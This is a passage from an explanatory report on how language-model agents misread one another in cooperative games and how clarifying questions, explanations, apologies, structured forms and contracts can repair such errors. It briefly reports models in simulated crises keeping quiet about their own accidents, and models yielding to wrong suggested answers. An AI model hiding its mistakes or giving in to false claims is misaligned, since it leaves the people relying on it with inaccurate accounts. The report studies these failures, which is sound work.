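The experiment would also have to be larger than most existing ones. An experimenter would need about 900 games in each condition to reliably detect a difference between 80 and 85 per cent cooperation, with one result per game. Buscemi and colleagues ran 20 or 50 games for each combination of model, game, pairing and type of message, and Lore and Heydari ran 100, so a drop of 5 percentage points in cooperation could easily go unnoticed.

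## Catching and repairing a misreading

In the shared-database example, B misread one sentence, "All done, the duplicates are yours", and the two agents took turns skipping their work. A could have prevented this by writing a clearer report. B could have asked what A meant before it skipped a night, and either agent could have ended the cycle later by explaining itself. Researchers have measured the effect of clearer reports between language models, but there is much less evidence on asking for clarification or explaining afterwards.

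### Rewording a message before sending it

In their fourth experiment, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrite 1,579 factual questions before the same five receivers read them. They first listed eight features of wording that a rewriter can change without changing the task, such as a pronoun, a long question, or no statement of what the answer should be. They tested 4,255 rewrites of 600 other questions on all five receivers and estimated how much each feature raised each receiver's risk of misreading.

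For a new question, the program prompted the rewriter to produce four versions, removing up to three of the riskiest features. A separate call to the same model rejected any version that changed the task. The program then sent the version with the lowest predicted risk, or the original if no version was predicted to be a clear improvement. For comparison, the researchers also generated rewrites with only an instruction to be clear.

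| Message sent | Misread (%) | Answered wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 4.16 | 59.3 |
| Unguided rewrite, first valid version | 3.85 | 58.2 |
| Unguided rewrite, lowest predicted risk | 3.47 | 58.2 |
| Guided rewrite, first valid version | 2.29 | 58.3 |
| Guided rewrite, lowest predicted risk | 2.31 | 58.3 |

Guidance produced most of the improvement, and it usually led to the same repair. Of the messages that the guided rewriter changed, 97 per cent kept the question and added a line stating the expected output, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." Unguided rewrites omitted this line 95 per cent of the time, and three of the five receivers misread them slightly more often than the original messages. A model told only to write clearly may therefore polish the sentence and still omit what the reader needs.

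The drop from 4.16 to 2.31 per cent probably overstates the benefit. The added line supplies what the test asked about, such as whether to name a particular thing or its category. Receivers were no more likely to answer correctly after guided rewrites than after unguided ones. More than half of the improvement also came from Nemotron, the model that tended to avoid the last option in the test. For the other four receivers, the average fell from 3.0 to 2.0 per cent.

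Rewriting can also introduce errors. In an earlier version of the method, the rewriter copied words such as "kind" and "attribute" from its instructions into 7 per cent of messages. One receiver, gpt-oss, took these words literally. On questions whose answer was a class, it misread the rewrites 2.65 percentage points more often than the originals.

In a game, the sender would make the equivalent repair by stating what it wants the receiver to do. "If you cut your order, I'll cut mine" is harder to mistake for a threat when followed by "I'd like us both to order less". Yang and colleagues did not test offers or threats, so this is an extrapolation.

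### Why knowing the reader helped so little

The program chose its rewrites using an estimate of which model would read them. Replacing this estimate with equal odds for all five models changed only 2 of 7,895 decisions. In a fifth experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether a sender should spend effort learning more about its receiver.

Before sending its message, the sender in this experiment could ask the receiver one factual test question, rather than a question about what a message meant. Some models are more likely than others to answer a given question correctly, so the sender used the result to update its estimate of which model the receiver was. It then chose between the original message and four unguided rewrites. The sender asked the question only if it expected the benefit of a better choice of message to exceed the penalty for asking, which the researchers set at one thousandth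 of the penalty for a misreading.

Over 99,435 trials, the sender made a query 18 per cent of the time, and misreading fell from 3.84 to 3.79 per cent. That is about 400 queries for each misreading prevented. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,400 new questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Better queries would hardly have helped, because misreading only fell to 3.77 per cent when the researchers told the sender which model it was dealing with. Information about a receiver is useful only if it changes which message the sender should choose. If r_j is the risk that a receiver misreads version j, and E is the average over possible receivers, the most that this information can be worth is

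$$\min_j \mathrm{E}[r_j] - \mathrm{E}[\min_j r_j]$$

The first term is the risk when the sender must send everyone the same version, and the second is the risk when it can send each receiver the version that receiver is least likely to misread. Suppose two receivers are equally likely. One misreads version X 10 per cent of the time and version Y 5 per cent, while the other misreads X 2 per cent of the time and Y 1 per cent. The first receiver is five times as error-prone, but Y is better for both, so knowing which one will read the message doesn't reduce the risk. If the second receiver misread Y 4 per cent of the time, X would be better for that receiver, and knowing the receiver would reduce the average risk from 4.5 to 3.5 per cent.

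In half of the experiment's questions, one version was best for all five receivers. Agents in a negotiation might differ more in which wording suits them. For example, one might treat "we could do 90" as a commitment while another doesn't. In any case, the result is little evidence of whether it helps to ask a receiver what it understood.

### Asking before retaliating

People often check that they have understood each other. Abbaschian cites research in which speakers started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and another study in which people did so less often when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent.

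An agent can check its understanding by restating a message in its own words. If B had replied "So your half still has duplicates?" instead of "Understood", A would have seen the mistake at once. Restating every message would make the exchange longer and use more tokens. It is more efficient for B to ask only when its reading would lead it to retaliate, because only then can the answer prevent a feud.

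Whether a question is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let q be the probability that B has misread the message, L the points B would lose in a feud, and c the cost of asking. If B would otherwise retaliate, and A's answer settles the matter, then B should ask if

$$qL > c$$

If B has misread the message, asking saves it L points. If A really did defect, B retaliates anyway and has only wasted c.

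For two tit-for-tat players with the usual payoffs, B gains 2 points in the first round of the feud, loses 3 in the second, gains 2 in the third, and so on. If each round has a probability w of leading to another, then

$$L = \frac{3w-2}{1-w^2}$$

With w = 0.9, L is about 3.7 points. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it misread the message, and a question and its answer use up 0.1 points. B should ask, because it can expect to save 0.2 × 3.7, or 0.74 points. At these values, a question is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2.7 per cent, so even the overconfident agent in the server example, which put the chance at 3 per cent, would have a reason to ask. A question is worth more in a longer relationship, because L rises from 1.1 points in a game with an average length of five rounds to about 24 in one of fifty.

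B's calculation leaves out A's losses, which come to 6.3 points when w = 0.9. If B loses many points by asking, it may therefore ask less often than would be best for the pair, and A would benefit from reducing that loss, for instance by inviting questions. The rule also changes if B would otherwise forgive A. Asking then keeps B from forgiving a real defector, so B should compare the points it loses by asking with 1 − q times the loss from forgiving a defector. A's answer may not settle the matter, since a real defector can claim to have been misunderstood.

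### Confirmations that never end

A's answer can get lost too, so B might confirm it, and A might confirm the confirmation. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that such a chain may never give both sides enough certainty to act.

In a simplified version, agents A and B can each stay with an old system or switch to a new one, which is ready less than half the time. Only A learns whether it is ready. If it is, each agent gains 1 point when both switch, but an agent that switches alone loses 2. If it isn't ready, an agent that switches always loses 2. Staying always gives 0. When the system is ready, A's computer automatically notifies B's, B's computer confirms the message, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, so the computers send 100 messages on average.

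One might expect both agents to switch after so many confirmations, but the following reasoning rules it out:

1. If B receives nothing, the system probably isn't ready, so B stays.
2. If A's computer sends one message and receives no confirmation, either the message or its confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because the confirmation could only get lost if the message had arrived. If the message got lost, B stays, so A would more likely than not lose 2 points by switching, for a smaller chance of gaining 1. A therefore stays.
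3. If B's computer receives one message, confirms it and hears nothing more, its confirmation probably got lost. A then stays, so B stays as well.

The same argument applies after every further message, so neither agent ever switches. Both may know that the system is ready, and know that the other knows, but this never becomes common knowledge, which would also require each to know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

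In practice, agents can avoid the problem by stopping early. Suppose A sends one message, which B doesn't confirm. A switches whenever the system is ready, and B switches whenever it receives the message, so they coordinate 99 per cent of the time the system is ready. A's expected gain when the system is ready is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.97 points, and neither agent could do better by changing its plan.

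Agents can also recover from a failure more easily in a repeated game, because they can discover it in one round and correct it in the next. After the misread joke, for instance, one credible answer from A could reassure B enough to cooperate, even if B isn't certain that A still wants to.

In Rubinstein's electronic mail game, messages can get lost but are never misread. A sender may notice that a message was lost, but a receiver that misreads a message can still truthfully confirm that it arrived. A restatement in the receiver's own words can therefore reveal a misreading that any number of automatic receipts would miss.

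### Explaining, apologising and forgiving

Suppose B doesn't ask and skips the third night. A could ask why before skipping the fourth. B would quote the report, A would explain what it meant, and B would correct its record.

If both then returned to work, B would have 8 points from the third and fourth nights and A only 3. B could instead apologise by working on the fourth night while A skipped. Each would have 5 points, compared with 6 if there had been no misreading. Contrition can work here because B has learned from A's explanation that it was at fault.

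An agent gives up nothing by apologizing in words alone. But if B accepts a skipped night, it loses 3 points, which is more than the 2 it gained by skipping, so an agent cannot profit by pretending that it misread a report. However, the agent does have to keep its word and return to work.

There is little evidence on whether language models would do any of this. The models in Payne's simulated crises kept quiet about their accidents, and none of the experiments described here has language-model agents apologise after a misreading.

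Generous tit-for-tat doesn't require agents to explain themselves, so it works even if they cannot talk or would misread any explanation. After an isolated misreading, two agents using this strategy retaliate twice on average, which lowers their combined score by 2 points. An explanation can prevent at most that loss.

If B misreads the same phrase in every round, though, the pair loses about 1.7 points a round, or 17 over ten rounds. One successful explanation would correct the misreading, which forgiveness leaves in place. Too much generosity also makes an agent easier to exploit.

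Generosity can even remove the misreader's reason to ask. After an isolated misreading, B gains 2 points by retaliating. A then retaliates with a probability of two thirds, and B loses 3 points if it does, so B's expected loss is also 2 points. Later retaliations cancel out in the same way, so on average only A loses. If the misreading recurs in every round, both lose, but A loses far more. A therefore has more reason to ask what went wrong, although it doesn't know about the misreading. An agent whose partner keeps defecting for no apparent reason should ask what the partner thinks has been happening.

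### How well language models handle corrections

Explanations help only if the receiver gives up a wrong reading and keeps a right one. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested five models on 2,511 math word problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not. In separate trials, they followed each reply by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the model's specific answer was correct, or asking "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was wrong for every problem. The ranges below show how results varied across the three follow-ups for problems that had an answer.

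| Model | Kept a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

No model did well on both counts. GPT-4o stuck to its answers whether they were right or wrong, while the DeepSeek model often changed them in either case. The right-hand column is based on few problems, only about 50 for Claude, because the models solved most problems at the first attempt. The overall accuracies the study reports for Mistral and DeepSeek after the follow-ups are lower than the table implies, so it is uncertain how much their accuracy fell.

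Claude resisted the suggested answer on problems that had a solution, but it gave that answer, 36, for 1,127 of the 2,600 problems that had none. GPT-4o did not tend to adopt the suggestion. Messages in a game may be more like the problems without a solution, since their wording often doesn't settle what the sender meant.

A stubborn receiver would keep its misreading after an honest explanation, and a suggestible one would accept a liar's excuse. But a sender has some authority on what it meant and can point to the words that B overlooked, whereas "Are you sure?" adds no information and someone who suggests 36 has no special authority on arithmetic. Models that resist those two challenges may therefore still accept a sender's explanation.

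Models also seldom ask for clarification. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations between people and language models. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, and users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of theirs. In another collection, where a person played the assistant, users corrected the assistant in only 3 per cent of turns. The human assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns, so the models' failure to ask cannot explain the whole difference. The human assistants may have understood more to begin with, or had easier tasks.

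Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In one collection, 12 per cent of users' first messages dealt with a misunderstanding, but after such a message, the next one did too 30 per cent of the time. This may be because one failure leads to another, or only because some requests are hard throughout.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from opening requests that seemed likely to need clarification or a follow-up question. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the appropriate step in 2 per cent of these cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 54 per cent on the whole test with a separate program telling it when to ask. Models without this help averaged 23 per cent. But the researchers had used the same kind of program to choose the test requests, which makes the comparison partly circular. The result still suggests that models can ask if something prompts them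 to, so a developer could instruct an agent to ask before it retaliates.

An agent must also detect that something has gone wrong. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 chats in which people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system. In one, a helper wrote "try" before a command, and the other person typed "try" as part of the command. The computer returned an error saying there was no such command. GPT-4o, which read the chats as an observer, flagged a problem at this point but gave the wrong cause.

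GPT-4o found 71 per cent of the misunderstandings that human annotators had marked, but only 40 per cent of the passages it flagged contained one. It was more likely to find a misunderstanding when someone had explicitly asked for an explanation. The annotators often disagreed with one another too.

Sarkar and colleagues also report that people left 31 per cent of requests for repair unanswered in chats that made no progress, compared with 23 per cent in the others. These figures come from 36 and 75 requests respectively, so the difference could easily be chance.

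Nearly all of this evidence comes from people talking to models or to one another, and many of the models are now several generations old. Two agents talking to each other may behave differently. For example, if the sender rarely changes its answer and the receiver readily accepts what it is told, they may quickly agree on what the sender says even if it is false.

### Fixed message types and contracts

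Agents can avoid some misreadings by not using free-form sentences. In the database example, A could have filled in a form:

| Field | A's entry |
|---|---|
| Type of message | Report |
| Sender cleaned its own half | Yes |
| Duplicates remaining in sender's half | 0 |
| Duplicates found in receiver's half | 14 |

B could hardly have read this as saying that A had skipped its work. Fields for message type and any conditions would also help agents tell an offer from a threat, or a conditional promise from an unconditional one.

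A form can only hold what its designer anticipated. If it has a field for skipped rounds but none for compensation, an agent cannot write "I may have to skip round 8 for maintenance, but I'll make it up to you". Its partner then learns about the possible skipped round but not the offer to make up for it, as would happen with a bad summary. Fields can also be ambiguous. A promise to stay off a server "until Friday" is no clearer in a box labelled "end date" unless the agents have agreed whether Friday is included. Developers could let agents add free text to a form, but would then need a rule for cases where the text and the fields conflict. Agents can also lie as easily on a form as they can in free text.

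A contract goes further by changing the payoffs. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. A lone defector now gets 2 points instead of 5, and its partner gets 3 instead of 0. Each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so neither has to interpret the other's promises.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation: repeating the game, showing players their partner's past conduct, and letting a mediator move for players that delegate to it. The study tested six language models in four games. The models always defected when they played once without any of these arrangements. Contracts and mediators led to the most cooperation, while repetition worked much less well when the models faced a variety of partners.

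Contracts have limits outside such games. The parties must be able to transfer something of value, and someone must enforce the payment. The parties can also misread the terms when they sign. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts tied payments to moves that the program could observe. In the database example, B would have claimed a penalty from A because of its misreading, and an enforcer that relied on B's account would have punished A even though A had done its work. To avoid this, the enforcer would have to inspect A's half of the database. But a program that can do that could also show B every night whether A has cleaned its half, and B would not have to rely on A's report.
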